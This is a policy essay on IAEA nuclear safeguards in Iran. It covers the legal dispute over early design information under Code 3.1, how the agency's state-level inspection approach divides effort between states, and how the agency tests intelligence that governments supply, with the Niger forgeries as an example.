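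Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel network at Isfahan, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed much of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the same tunnels. If both beliefs are correct, Iran may have uranium enriched to 60% near a plant that could enrich it further. The agency doesn't know whether the plant works or has centrifuges installed.

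Iran is clearly late with the design under the modified version. Under the original, it depends on when the plant receives uranium. If any arrived before 9 December 2025, which was 180 days after Iran first mentioned the plant, then Iran normally owed the agency the design before that first mention. If the plant is still empty and will stay empty for another six months, Iran is within the deadline. Inspectors would have to visit the plant to settle the question, and Iran won't let them.

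If Iran had followed the modified version, inspectors would probably have known the plant's location and layout before the bombing. Iran might have hidden the plant anyway, but in June 2025 it agreed to a visit almost immediately, which suggests that it did not then intend to keep inspectors out entirely.

The agency has also received no early design information for several reactors that Iran has publicly announced. In June 2023 Iran's nuclear organisation wrote on its website that it had chosen sites for new power reactors and a research reactor. That November its head, Mohammad Eslami, spoke of digging the foundations of the main building of a reactor called IR-360 within days. Iran had presumably decided to build that reactor by then, so the modified version would already have required a report.

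In a March 2024 note, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024), Iran replied that it had provided general information about its planned facilities and would send the rest "in due time". Iran does not always wait for the old deadline to declare a facility. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) lists a power reactor at Darkhovin among the declared facilities, although it is in the early stages of construction and contains no nuclear material.

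The agency considers the missing reactor designs a significant obstacle to its work. They are less worrying than the Isfahan plant, though, because satellite images can show a power reactor being built over several years. An enrichment plant can fit inside a tunnel, so the agency depends much more on the state to report it.

### Can Iran go back to the old version?

The agency's case has three premises:

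1. The Subsidiary Arrangements bind Iran.
2. Under Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement, only Iran and the agency together can change them.
3. Iran accepted the modified version in 2003, and the agency has never agreed to change it back.

If all three are true, the 1976 text no longer applies and Iran cannot revive it alone.

Iran can hardly deny that the Subsidiary Arrangements bind it, because they also contain the 180-day deadline it claims to follow. Article 39 lets the two sides change the arrangements by agreement without amending the treaty. The agency makes a small inference from this, that the arrangements can be changed only by agreement. That seems right, because the provision would be pointless if either side could make changes alone.

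Iran has a better chance if it challenges its 2003 acceptance of the modified version. In 2007 it argued that its parliament had never ratified that version. But Article 39 doesn't require ratification, and Iran applied the modified version for four years without it. Under the general law of treaties, a state can get out of an agreement on these grounds only if its government manifestly broke a fundamental rule of domestic law in making it. If parliament had to approve every change to these technical rules, Iran would also need to show that parliament had approved the 1976 text.

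Iran also presented its 2007 decision as a response to the Board, which had sent Iran's case to the Security Council the year before. A state may suspend a treaty if the other side commits a serious enough breach. But the Statute expressly provides for the Board to report non-compliance to the Council, so to justify suspension on this ground, Iran would have to show that the Board had misused this power.

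Since 2021 Iran has relied on a different argument. In the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran's mission in Vienna maintains that the modified version "does not constitute a safeguards obligation". It argues that Iran took on the modified version under the nuclear deal and could drop it along with the deal's other extra monitoring. Paragraph 65 of the deal's first annex does contain a promise to apply the modified version, but Iran had accepted the rule 12 years earlier. Repeating a promise in a second contract doesn't usually cancel the first, particularly when the other party to the first contract, here the IAEA, is not a party to the second.

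Iran could answer that its 2007 suspension ended the original commitment, so the deal created a new one. But this assumes that the suspension was valid, which is the point in dispute.

Outside experts have disagreed about Iran's obligations. After the Fordow disclosure, James Acton, a physicist working on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that Iran had violated them. Daniel Joyner, an American professor of international law, questioned in 2010 whether Iran had been legally bound to disclose the plant earlier. No tribunal has ruled on the point. In June 2024 the Board called the modified version "a legal obligation for Iran" (IAEA 2025), and the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, also holds that Iran cannot suspend it unilaterally. These statements show how isolated Iran is, but they come from its opponents in the dispute, and the argument from Article 39 is strong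 enough without them.

Security Council resolution 1929, which ordered Iran in 2010 to apply the modified version, separately supports the same conclusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that Iran did not comply with most of what the Council's resolutions required. The 2015 deal led the Council to end those resolutions, and they returned with the UN sanctions in September 2025. Iran regards their return as null and void. Even if Iran is right, the argument from Article 39 is unaffected. When Iran stopped applying the modified version in 2021, resolution 1929 was not in force, so the agency could rely only on the safeguards agreement.

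### A breach of what?

In March 2009, six months before Fordow became public, the IAEA's Legal Adviser told the Board he agreed that Iran could not suspend the modified version unilaterally and that its conduct was inconsistent with its Subsidiary Arrangements. But he found it difficult to conclude that following the original version was in itself non-compliance with the safeguards agreement, or a breach of it. Article 42 of the agreement requires design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and the agency had for many years accepted the original version's 180-day deadline as meeting that requirement.

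This distinction matters because the Statute requires the Board to report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council. In the Legal Adviser's view, a state could miss the deadline in its Subsidiary Arrangements without triggering such a report.

The text allows a firmer answer than his, though his caution is understandable. Article 42 also leaves the time limits for new facilities to the Subsidiary Arrangements. If the current limit is the decision to build, a state that waits until 180 days before uranium arrives has missed the limit the treaty refers to. The opposing argument is that a finding of non-compliance can lead to sanctions, which would be disproportionate for a late drawing, a much smaller matter than missing uranium.

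The IAEA's wording has become firmer. In November 2025, it described Iran's decision as contrary to obligations in Article 39 and the Subsidiary Arrangements. In its February 2026 report, it wrote that Iran was acting "contrary to its NPT Safeguards Agreement". In a resolution of 10 June 2026, the Board stressed that Iran could not amend or suspend the agreement unilaterally.

The Board nevertheless based its 2025 finding of non-compliance on Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities, not on Code 3.1. The same investigation led to the Board's report to the Security Council in September 2026, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). By then, Iran had not applied the modified version of Code 3.1 for more than five years.

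### Rules outside the main treaty

A rule in the Subsidiary Arrangements is probably easier to abandon in practice than one in the safeguards agreement, although legally both need the agency's consent to change. A government can drop a single technical rule and insist that it still honours the NPT, whereas leaving the treaty requires three months' notice and a formal statement of reasons. Subsidiary Arrangements are also usually confidential, so outsiders may not know exactly what a state has accepted. A state also has less to fear from a breach if lawyers hesitate to call it non-compliance.

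The same flexibility made the early deadline possible, because the Secretariat could introduce it by agreement with one government at a time, without asking dozens of parliaments to amend their treaties. Nearly all those governments have kept to it. According to the agency, Iran is the only state with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not apply the modified version. One country's conduct is thin evidence that side arrangements are generally weak, although Iran is where the agency most needed this one to be followed.

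Putting a rule in a full treaty doesn't guarantee that a state will keep it either. Iran dropped the Additional Protocol on the same day as the modified rule on early design information, and it had a much better legal argument for dropping the protocol, which it had never ratified. The modified rule was in the Subsidiary Arrangements, so it at least took effect without needing parliament's approval.

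It would help if the treaty set the consequence of a breach and left the detail to other documents. The safeguards agreement could provide that missing any deadline in the Subsidiary Arrangements breaches the agreement itself, and that an agreed deadline stays in force until both sides sign a new one. The agency could still update its technical rules by exchanging letters, but a state that went back to an old version could no longer claim to have broken only a side arrangement. Iran might have acted the same way in 2021, but the Board would have had a clear breach to consider four years before the Isfahan plant appeared on its list.

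## Equal treatment of states against targeting by risk

Until June 2025, inspectors went to Iran's nuclear facilities almost every day, while they may visit an ordinary power reactor elsewhere only once a year. The agency plans this uneven coverage itself, within the limits of each safeguards agreement, and no government has to approve the plan for another country. This is one of the inspectorate's larger freedoms. States tolerate it as long as they believe the agency treats them equally, but they disagree about what equal treatment means.

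### Three meanings of equal treatment

Equal treatment can mean applying the same rules to every state with the same type of agreement. The results may still differ, just as a rich household owes more than a poor one under the same tax law.

Equal treatment can also mean the same effort per facility, so that two identical reactors get the same number of visits whatever state they are in. States never agreed to this for different kinds of plant. INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to concentrate on the stages that handle material close to weapons-usable form and to do as little as possible elsewhere. It also lists the character of a state's nuclear industry among the factors that should determine how often inspectors visit.

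A state may instead want the same standard of proof, meaning that the agency needs equally strong evidence before it vouches for any state or accuses one. This usually takes unequal effort. Suppose a government wants plutonium for a bomb. It must remove spent fuel from a reactor and then process the fuel in a secret plant. If inspectors have a chance *p* of noticing the missing fuel and an independent chance *q* of finding the plant, their chance of catching at least one of the two steps is

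1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Say the agency wants this to be 90% everywhere. In a state with an Additional Protocol, where inspectors can see many more buildings, *q* might be 80%, and then *p* needs to be only 50%. In a state without one, *q* might be 20%, and *p* has to rise to 87.5%, which means more visits to the reactor or more thorough ones. If both states got the lighter inspections, the agency's chance of catching the second would be only 60%. (The percentages are invented.)

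When the IAEA promises not to discriminate among states, it mostly means that the same rules apply to all of them. A state that counts the inspectors it receives is more likely to judge equal treatment by inspection effort per facility.

### The Safeguards Criteria

The agency once came much closer to equal effort. Larrimore recalls in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that Jon Jennekens, who took over the Department of Safeguards in 1987, wanted more consistent inspections around the world. A team with Larrimore as its technical secretary spent three years writing a common rulebook, the Safeguards Criteria, which took effect in 1991.

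For each type of facility and material, the Criteria set how often inspectors should visit and how much they should check. The frequency of visits was based on the timeliness goals, such as three months for spent fuel. The amount of checking was based on a target detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the material and the purpose of the visit. A 90% target means that if a state had removed a given amount of material, the planned checks would have a 90% chance of revealing it.

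The drafters assumed that any state might have everything it needed to make a bomb. This was unrealistic for most countries, but it spared the agency from having to say which governments it suspected. It also meant that the amount and type of declared material largely determined where inspectors went. Japan, Germany and Canada had large civilian programmes and so received a lot of inspection, although few governments expected any of them to build a bomb. Iraq had little declared material and got two visits a year. Larrimore remembers that states with large programmes steadily pressed for efficiency and felt that the agency was inspecting them too much.

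Another weakness of the Criteria was that they listed the tasks for each facility without stating what the tasks were meant to detect. The agency later admitted that its staff had concentrated on completing the list. An inspector could finish every task at a reactor without anyone asking whether the state was building a secret plant to process the fuel.

Larrimore defends the Criteria against the charge that they were inflexible. In his view, they suited states that wanted to meet their obligations but were not enough where facts gave reason to doubt a state's compliance. That is a large concession, because inspectors can't know in advance which group a state belongs to.

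The first big departure from the Criteria was integrated safeguards, which the agency began applying in 2001 to individual states that had the broader conclusion. Once analysts were satisfied that a country had no hidden reprocessing plant, stolen spent fuel was a less urgent danger, and the agency could extend its timeliness goal for that fuel from three months to a year. In Rockwood's example, inspections of a power reactor drop from four a year to one. The planners' motto was "differentiation without discrimination". Inspection effort per reactor now differed between countries, but any state with a comprehensive agreement could earn the reduction by accepting the protocol and passing the evaluation.

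### How the state-level approach works

The state-level approach takes this idea further. The Secretariat writes an internal plan for each state, also called a state-level approach, by considering what the state could do and then working out what inspectors should look for. A small team of specialists, led by the officer responsible for that state, does most of the work on each plan.

The team first collects facts under six headings, known as state-specific factors. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) calls the list exhaustive.

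| State-specific factor | How it can change the plan |
|---|---|
| Type of agreement and latest safeguards conclusion | The broader conclusion allows lighter routine inspection |
| Nuclear industry and related technical skills | An enrichment plant opens routes to a bomb that a lone reactor does not |
| Quality of the national accounting authority | The agency may inspect jointly with it or use its data |
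| Measures that are practicable in the country | Remote cameras may replace some visits |
| Cooperation with the agency | Prompt, accurate reports can reduce the number of checks |
| The agency's past experience there | Frequent power cuts may rule out some electronic equipment |

Next comes acquisition path analysis. The team works out every technically plausible route by which the state could get material for a weapon, and breaks each route into steps. It does not ask whether the government wants a bomb. For a country with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor, one route in the agency's example has four steps:

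1. Take declared uranium from the conversion plant.
2. Make it into targets (pieces of uranium for irradiation) in a secret workshop.
3. Irradiate the targets in the declared reactor, which produces plutonium.
4. Extract the plutonium in a secret plant.

The agency then turns each step into a technical objective, a specific thing to detect. Inspectors at the conversion plant look for missing uranium, and those at the reactor look for signs of unreported targets. The workshop and the extraction plant are harder to find because the state has not declared them. To look for them, the agency can study scientific papers and satellite images or, if the state has an Additional Protocol, visit other buildings.

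The team then ranks the objectives. An objective ranks higher if meeting it would interrupt several routes or if it concerns material nearly ready for a weapon. The ranking also depends on how easily the state could carry out the step the objective covers and how well the agency could detect it. Where possible, the team names more than one way to meet an objective so that it can compare their costs.

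The agency uses the ranking to draw up an annual implementation plan, which schedules inspections and desk work. It consults the state about the work on its territory, including any changes to that work. At the end of the year, staff check whether inspectors carried out the plan and whether it met the objectives, and can add work to the next year's plan. A departmental committee reviews new approaches, partly to keep one team from being much stricter than another.

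Most of this is technical, but the cooperation factor is more delicate. It covers late reports, obstructed visits, and whether a state accepts the inspectors the agency proposes and gives them visas. A state that lawfully refuses an inspector may therefore get closer scrutiny. This gives the agency a rare way to respond to refusals, though a government could fairly object that it is being penalized for using a legal right. The factor also comes close to judging intentions, which the path analysis avoids, because people often take poor cooperation as a sign that a state is hiding something.

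### Dividing 1,000 inspection days

Suppose the agency has 1,000 inspection days for two states, where a day is one inspector's work for one day. State A has 60 ordinary power plants, an Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion. State B has no Additional Protocol and four facilities: an enrichment plant that holds some highly enriched uranium, a conversion plant, a research reactor and a fuel store. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that neither state's agreement sets a lower ceiling on inspection days.

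| | Equal days per facility | Safeguards Criteria | State-level approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, total | 938 | 720 | 360 |
| State B, total | 62 | 280 | 640 |
| State A, days per facility | about 16 | 12 | 6 |
| State B, days per facility | about 16 | 70 | 160 |

Under the Criteria, the three-month goal for spent fuel means four visits a year to each power plant. Each visit takes three days' work, so inspecting State A takes 720 days. The other 280 days go to State B, where monthly visits of 16 days' work to the enrichment plant use 192 and the remaining facilities share 88.

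Under the state-level approach, one visit a year to each of State A's plants is enough, and these visits take 180 days in total. The agency spends another 180 days on unannounced visits to some of the plants and visits to other buildings in the country. That leaves 640 days for State B, where nearly every route to a bomb goes through the enrichment plant and inspectors have few rights to look elsewhere. They might spend 400 days at that plant and 240 at the other three facilities.

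State B now has more than twice as many inspection days as before, although it has built nothing new and broken no rule. If equal treatment means equal effort per facility, its complaint is justified. But dividing the days equally would assign 938 of them to State A's power plants and leave about 16 a year for the one plant that can make bomb material directly, too few to reassure most of State B's neighbours.

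### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

By 2012 the agency had state-level approaches for several dozen states, all of which had received the broader conclusion, and it wanted to extend these approaches to all states. In the IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2012–2013*, the Department of Safeguards wrote that it wanted its work "to be more focused on areas of concern". This wording was poorly chosen, because a government could reasonably ask whose concerns would count.

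Russia led the objections at the General Conference in September 2012, and other states shared some of them. According to Rockwood, the critics feared that the agency would make political and subjective judgements about states. They wanted definitions of loose terms such as "safeguards-relevant information", which could include intelligence from other governments. They also questioned whether the Secretariat could adopt the new system without approval from the Board or the General Conference. Some suspected the Secretariat of making decisions in secret or planning measures that went beyond the safeguards agreements.

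Rockwood found Russia's challenge surprising because Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive safeguards agreement. But Russia could still have worried about the precedent without being a target itself.

The conference asked Director General Yukiya Amano for an explanation. His first answer was the IAEA's 11-page *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). It listed non-discrimination among the principles of safeguards and stated that state-specific factors "are not used to rate or grade States". Many Board members expressed support in September 2013, but the Board only took note of the report and of Amano's promise of a second one. Taking note implies neither approval nor disapproval. According to Arms Control Law's *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013), a post on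 a blog that shared the critics' concerns, many states still objected to mentioning the state-level concept in that month's General Conference resolution on safeguards.

The Secretariat held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014. The second report, several times as long as the first, came out in August and gave more specific assurances:

- The approach creates no new rights or duties for either side and does not reinterpret the old ones.
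- Accounting for declared material, with checks on the spot, remains the core of safeguards.
- In states without the broader conclusion, the Criteria remain the main basis for work at declared facilities.
- The agency will consult a state before it changes how it inspects there.
- The aim is to make better use of effort within each state, "not to shift verification effort from one group of States to another".

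The last assurance is hard to reconcile with a fixed budget. In the example above, State A loses 360 days and State B gains 360, which is a shift between states whatever the aim. If the agency kept State B near its old 280 days, as the assurance about the Criteria suggests, it would have about 360 days left over. It could easily use them, since the material under safeguards had grown by 14% in five years. But they would then go to countries with growing nuclear industries, and the division of effort between states would still change.

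The second report also explained that in nuclear-weapon states and states with item-specific agreements, analysts would study only how a state could withdraw or misuse the items under safeguards. Russia, a nuclear-weapon state, would therefore face a much narrower inquiry than Brazil, which has a comprehensive agreement. This difference follows from the agreements, in which the five nuclear-weapon states negotiated lighter safeguards. "The same rules" can therefore mean equal treatment only among states with comprehensive agreements.

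Both reports recommended only that the Board take note of the concept, not approve it, and the Secretariat went on extending the approach after 2014. Critics could therefore say that the Board had never endorsed it, but the inspectorate also kept control of the method. If the Board had to approve the factors and their weights, states would be negotiating over how closely the agency should inspect them.

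Rockwood argues that "state-level concept" was just a new name for an established practice. The agency had evaluated states as a whole since the reforms that followed the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and since 2006 the General Conference itself had urged it to use state-level approaches. She concedes that the Secretariat needed to explain itself better.

*A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (Mayhew, 2021) reports that even Valery Bytchkov, who stresses how far the old procedures dealt with single facilities, supports her on the agency's legal authority and agrees that comprehensive agreements contain the provisions the approach needs. But an established practice can still be unfair, and the agency had so far tailored inspections only for states it had already cleared. For them, tailoring mostly meant fewer inspections, so they had little reason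 to complain. A state without the broader conclusion could expect more inspections. That may account for some of the alarm in 2012, though it doesn't explain Russia's part in it.

### The approach since 2014

In 2014 the agency had approaches for 53 states and planned to develop them for all the others. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats, it finished updating the original 53 in 2016 and has gradually added more. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) records that the Director General reported to the Board in 2018 on lessons from the states under integrated safeguards. More states also qualify for the lightest inspections now, with 75 receiving the broader conclusion for 2025. However, Larrimore noted in 2023 that the agency still used the Criteria, for example in states with item-specific agreements.

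The original 53 included Japan, Germany and Canada, which fits the complaint that the agency had been inspecting large, trusted programmes too much. They also included Libya and South Korea, which had both earlier failed to report nuclear work. This is some evidence that the agency doesn't hold a state's past against it forever. It is weaker evidence on whether the agency treats a state fairly while that state is under suspicion.

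Tariq Rauf, the former IAEA official, was more critical. He told Gevorgyan in March 2026 that the method can provide early warning, since analysts can watch a state that has reactors but no enrichment for attempts to buy enrichment technology. But he said the method became politicised as the agency began, to some extent, to rely on intelligence from certain states. The agency cannot verify this intelligence independently, and the supplier may forbid it to show the material to the accused state. He added that much of the push for the method came from the United States, including nuclear weapons laboratories that funded related work, so it became caught up in the rivalry between Washington and Moscow.

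The method's American origins don't show that it is biased, since a path analysis is right or wrong whoever paid to develop it. Rauf's point about intelligence is more serious. The agency answers that third parties supply very little of its information. This must be true by volume, because states send it around 700,000 accounting entries a year, but one tip about a warehouse can affect where inspectors go more than thousands of routine entries do.

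### Rules, discretion and predictable inspections

Uniform rules protect inspectors in two ways. If a government accuses them of bias, they can point to the rule that required the visit. They are also harder to lobby, because officials who can't reduce the number of inspections can't grant an ambassador's request for fewer. Under the state-level approach, officials can adjust the plan, and the agency has promised to discuss parts of it with the state. Most of these discussions are surely about practical matters such as cameras and access times, but they also give the state a chance to press for a lighter plan.

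The usual objection to uniform rules is that states can predict inspections, as Iraq did when it planned its crash programme. Suppose inspectors come every three months on a fixed schedule. A state that removes fuel the day after a visit has about 90 days before the next one. If the four visits fall on random days instead, the chance that at least one comes within the next 30 days is

1 − (1 − 30/365)⁴ ≈ 29%.

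The state can no longer count on even a month without an inspection. But this also weakens the agency's guarantee, because there is now a 32% chance that no inspector visits for 90 days.

Predictability is an argument against fixed dates more than against uniform rules, because a uniform rule can just as easily require random visits. The Criteria already provided for some randomisation, though Larrimore reported that it got under way more slowly than expected. By 2014 the agency could make unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 states.

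Inspectors need discretion mainly to look for undeclared sites. A fixed rule can set how often they visit a declared reactor, but they have to judge from the available clues which of a country's thousands of industrial buildings might contain centrifuges. Inspectors who visit only declared facilities will find a secret plant only by luck. It is hard to measure how many more plants they find when they can choose where to look, because plants that stay hidden are never counted.

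The best arrangement is probably a uniform minimum of inspection at declared facilities, with the agency free to decide what to do beyond that. This is close to what the agency promised in 2014 for states without the broader conclusion. Every state would know the minimum to expect, and a friendly government could not persuade the agency to skip inspection altogether. States would also need some way to check that the agency uses its discretion consistently.

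States can't yet check whether the IAEA treats them equally. They know the six factors it considers but not how much weight each carries, and every state's inspection plan is an internal document. Publishing the plans would be a mistake, because a state could see which routes to a bomb the agency watches least. The agency could safely publish more about its method, such as how many late reports it takes to change a state's cooperation record and how much extra inspection can follow.

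The agency could also test itself by having two teams plan inspections for the same country from the same file, with the country's name removed for one team. Large countries would be easy to recognise, so the test would work best with invented states or altered details. If the plans differed widely, the agency would have found either bias or inconsistency, and it would want to correct both. If it published inspection days for each group of states after a delay of, say, three years, members could check whether effort had shifted between groups.

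## Information supplied by states

Inspectors who are free to choose which buildings to check still need a reason to pick one over another. The IAEA has no spies or satellites of its own and can't intercept phone calls, so it often depends on governments to learn where a hidden site might be. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in 1995 that the IAEA's success would also depend on how well it could evaluate what governments told it.

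But governments can't share information they don't have. In the IAEA's memoir collection, *International Atomic Energy Agency*, Michael Wilson, Australia's representative on the Board from 1988 to 1993, recalls the criticism after Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered. He writes that nobody convincingly explained how an agency without intelligence information could have found a programme that sophisticated national services had missed.

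### Who controls each source

| Source | What the inspected state controls | What other states control |
|---|---|---|
| The state's declarations | Nearly everything in them | Trade reports that may contradict them |
| The agency's environmental samples | Whether inspectors get in | Some of the laboratories |
| Open sources, such as scientific papers and tenders | What its people may publish | Little, though they can plant stories |
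| Commercial satellite images | What is visible from above | The satellite companies' licences |
| Intelligence from member states | How well it keeps its secrets | What they pass on, when, and on what conditions |

Inspected states have less control over intelligence from other governments than over the IAEA's other sources of information, but those governments can report on rivals and withhold information about allies. The IAEA can expose false tips by checking them, but this doesn't make up for the information that governments withhold. Even accurate intelligence can therefore skew inspections towards states with powerful enemies.

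Satellite companies are more neutral, but they also answer to governments. A 1996 US law barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available elsewhere.

The dust samples that the agency collects itself come closest to independent evidence, because a state can't easily falsify what they contain. In 2003 inspectors found particles of enriched uranium in a Tehran workshop even though Iran had renovated it before they took samples. The agency also sends samples to laboratories under code numbers, so a laboratory doesn't know which country a sample came from.

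### Satellite photographs before the Board

After the failure in Iraq, Hans Blix proposed that the agency use information from national sources. Some governments and academics feared that the agency would become too dependent on Washington. The Board agreed but, according to Wilson, refused to pay for more staff to collect and assess intelligence.

The IAEA used information supplied by states against North Korea in February 1993. At a closed meeting, the Board saw satellite photographs showing how the appearance of a suspected nuclear site had changed over time as North Korea tried to conceal it. Wilson writes that the Board had never used such material before and that the photographs "tipped the scales decisively". Of the Board's 35 members, 22 sponsored a resolution backing Blix's request for access, which passed without a vote.

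North Korea objected that the agency had relied on information from the United States, including photographs. This was true, but the agency's own analysis of North Korean plutonium had already contradicted the country's declaration, and the United States had no control over that evidence. The objection would have been much stronger if the photographs had been the only evidence. Still, Board members could not know which photographs the United States had left out.

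The agency irritated some circles in Washington, which Wilson takes as a sign that it stayed reasonably independent. The irritation is weak evidence, since an agency can annoy a government by working slowly while still relying on it for leads.

### How the agency tests a tip

The IAEA doesn't publish its full procedure, but its investigations in Iraq and Iran show the usual steps:

1. Specialists examine the document itself, including its dates, format and signatures.
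2. Technical staff ask whether the work it describes makes sense.
3. Analysts compare it with information from elsewhere, such as the state's declarations, purchasing records and satellite images.
4. The agency puts questions to the accused state, and to any other state involved.
5. If doubts remain, inspectors ask to visit the place and take samples.

The accused state can block the last two steps by refusing to answer questions or let inspectors into a building. The government that supplied the tip can also weaken the fourth step by forbidding the agency to show its evidence.

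### The Niger letters

In the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, several states gave the IAEA documents about an alleged agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. The United States provided its set in February, after the agency asked for information. A CIA memo of 11 March 2003, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger*, records that American officials had expressed concern about whether the documents were genuine.

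The agency compared the format, contents and signatures of the papers with those of letters from Niger's government, according to VOA. One letter, dated October 2000, bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Outside experts agreed that the papers were forgeries, and Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council so on 7 March. In a memo written four days later, the CIA did not dispute his conclusion.

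American analysts could have confirmed sooner that the papers were forged. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that State Department analysts already thought the papers were probably fake in October 2002, and that a Senate committee faulted the CIA for not obtaining and examining them until much later. According to a court exhibit published by the US Department of Justice, the CIA received translations on 7 February 2003, but these lacked the mistakes in format and grammar that revealed the forgery. A summary or translation can therefore be much less useful to the IAEA than a copy of the original.

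The number of governments that supplied the papers did not show how reliable the papers were. If five governments pass on copies of the same forgery, the agency still has only one source.

In the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), ElBaradei wrote that these particular allegations were unfounded, but that this did not prove Iraq had never tried to import uranium. The agency also investigated aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, which some feared were for centrifuges, and found no evidence that Iraq wanted them for anything except rockets. Rejecting false intelligence did not enable the agency to restrain the governments that had used it, and the invasion began within two weeks of ElBaradei's statement on the forgeries.

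### The documents on Iran's weapons work

In 2005 the United States showed the agency documents that had reportedly come from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. They described work on uranium conversion, high explosives and a missile nose cone that might hold a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries. The agency had received much of the material only in electronic form and could not give Iran copies, which made it harder for Iran to respond and also gave it an excuse not to.

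By November 2011 the agency had information from more than ten states and from Iran, along with its own findings. It compared the technical details, names and dates, interviewed members of a smuggling network that had dealt with Iran, and judged the information credible overall. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on weapons before the end of 2003, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some technical skills.

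This case was much better supported than the one based on the Niger letters, though agreement among sources can mislead. In 2000 the CIA passed deliberately flawed designs for a bomb component to Iran's mission in Vienna, as a US trial later confirmed. An inspector who found such a design in Iran might have mistaken it for Iranian work.

The agency could test a later Israeli tip more directly. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly accused Iran of hiding nuclear material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, replied that the agency took no information at face value. Inspectors collected samples at the site in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. Israel had an obvious interest in accusing Iran, but the samples gave the agency evidence that did not depend on Israel's word.

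### Spying through the inspections in Iraq

Governments can also use inspectors to collect intelligence for themselves. UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and missiles after 1991, borrowed many of its experts from governments, which kept paying them. From 1996 it also intercepted Iraqi radio traffic to learn how guards hid equipment from inspectors. The interception served the inspections, but UNSCOM needed help from national intelligence services to carry it out.

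In January 1999 American officials told The New York Times that US spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM's inspection teams. Two months later The Washington Post, citing US government employees and documents, reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's monitoring system to eavesdrop on Iraq's military without the commission's knowledge. These accounts came largely from unnamed officials, but the officials were admitting their own government's conduct, so the basic charge is hard to doubt.

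It is less clear what the United States did with the information. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed units that protected Saddam Hussein, and some observers suspected that inspection data had been used to choose the targets, though the targets alone can't prove this. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other Council members had tried to use inspections for their own purposes, including to learn about Saddam's movements.

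Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and it could now cite American officials in support. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees. Blix, who led the new commission, insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors. Even under that rule, a government that suggests a site to inspect can learn from the next public report whether its guess was right.

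### What the confidentiality rules cover

Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 bars the agency from giving information it obtains through safeguards to any state, organisation or person. The agency may give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as the agency's duties require. The Additional Protocol adds a confidentiality regime that covers information handling, staff contracts and suspected breaches, and the Board must approve and review it.

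These rules mainly cover the Secretariat. The agency can dismiss an employee who leaks, but only a state can imprison them. The agency has even less power over the 35 governments on the Board, which receive its confidential reports and might show them to journalists. Reuters saw the 13 November 2026 report on Iran the day it was issued, according to its story on Al-Monitor, a Middle East news site.

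### Iran's claim that inspections could guide attacks

Iran has accused the IAEA of giving Israel sensitive data, including the identities of scientists who were later assassinated. The Iranian news agency ABNA repeats this charge in *Iran optužio Grossija za dvostruke standarde i šutnju o bombardovanju nuklearnih postrojenja*. In November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said that Grossi was passing information to Iran's enemies. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) cites no evidence from him and notes that the agency did not immediately respond.

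Israel had other ways to identify Iran's nuclear scientists and sites. A UN sanctions list publicly named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoun Abbasi in 2007, long before they died in attacks in 2020 and 2025. Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. If Iran is right that its enemies bombed the Isfahan enrichment plant, they probably didn't get the location from the IAEA, which still doesn't know where the plant is. None of this rules out a leak by an individual inspector, but Iran has not shown that one occurred.

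Iran has a stronger case when it argues that inspection data could guide future strikes, because this would not require a leak. According to the IAEA, the Board asked Grossi in November 2025 to include the locations of Iran's enriched uranium in his reports. If inspectors found the uranium and Grossi answered the request in full, the United States would learn where it was through the agency's normal reporting, as a member of the Board.

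The United States can also find targets without inspectors. Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026) reports that President Trump threatened in September to strike Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, after the United States observed activity there. Inspectors had not been inside. Their reports could have raised the risk of a strike if they had found uranium in the tunnels, or lowered it if they had found the tunnels empty.

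Grossi could sensibly compromise by reporting how much uranium inspectors had verified and sharing its exact locations with only a small group of staff. Board members would have to trust the Secretariat more than they do now, and Iran would have to believe that the group could keep the locations secret. But Iran would lose one of its better reasons for refusing to let inspectors count the uranium.

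Iran's foreign ministry also complains that the agency's reports help to justify war. An attacker may well exploit an accurate report, but if the agency withheld findings for that reason, a state could escape criticism by citing the threat from its enemies.

### Can satellite images replace inspectors?

If inspectors can't enter Iran's damaged plants, the agency can still use satellite images of them without Iran's permission. In 2026 it learned something about the outside of each site from these images.

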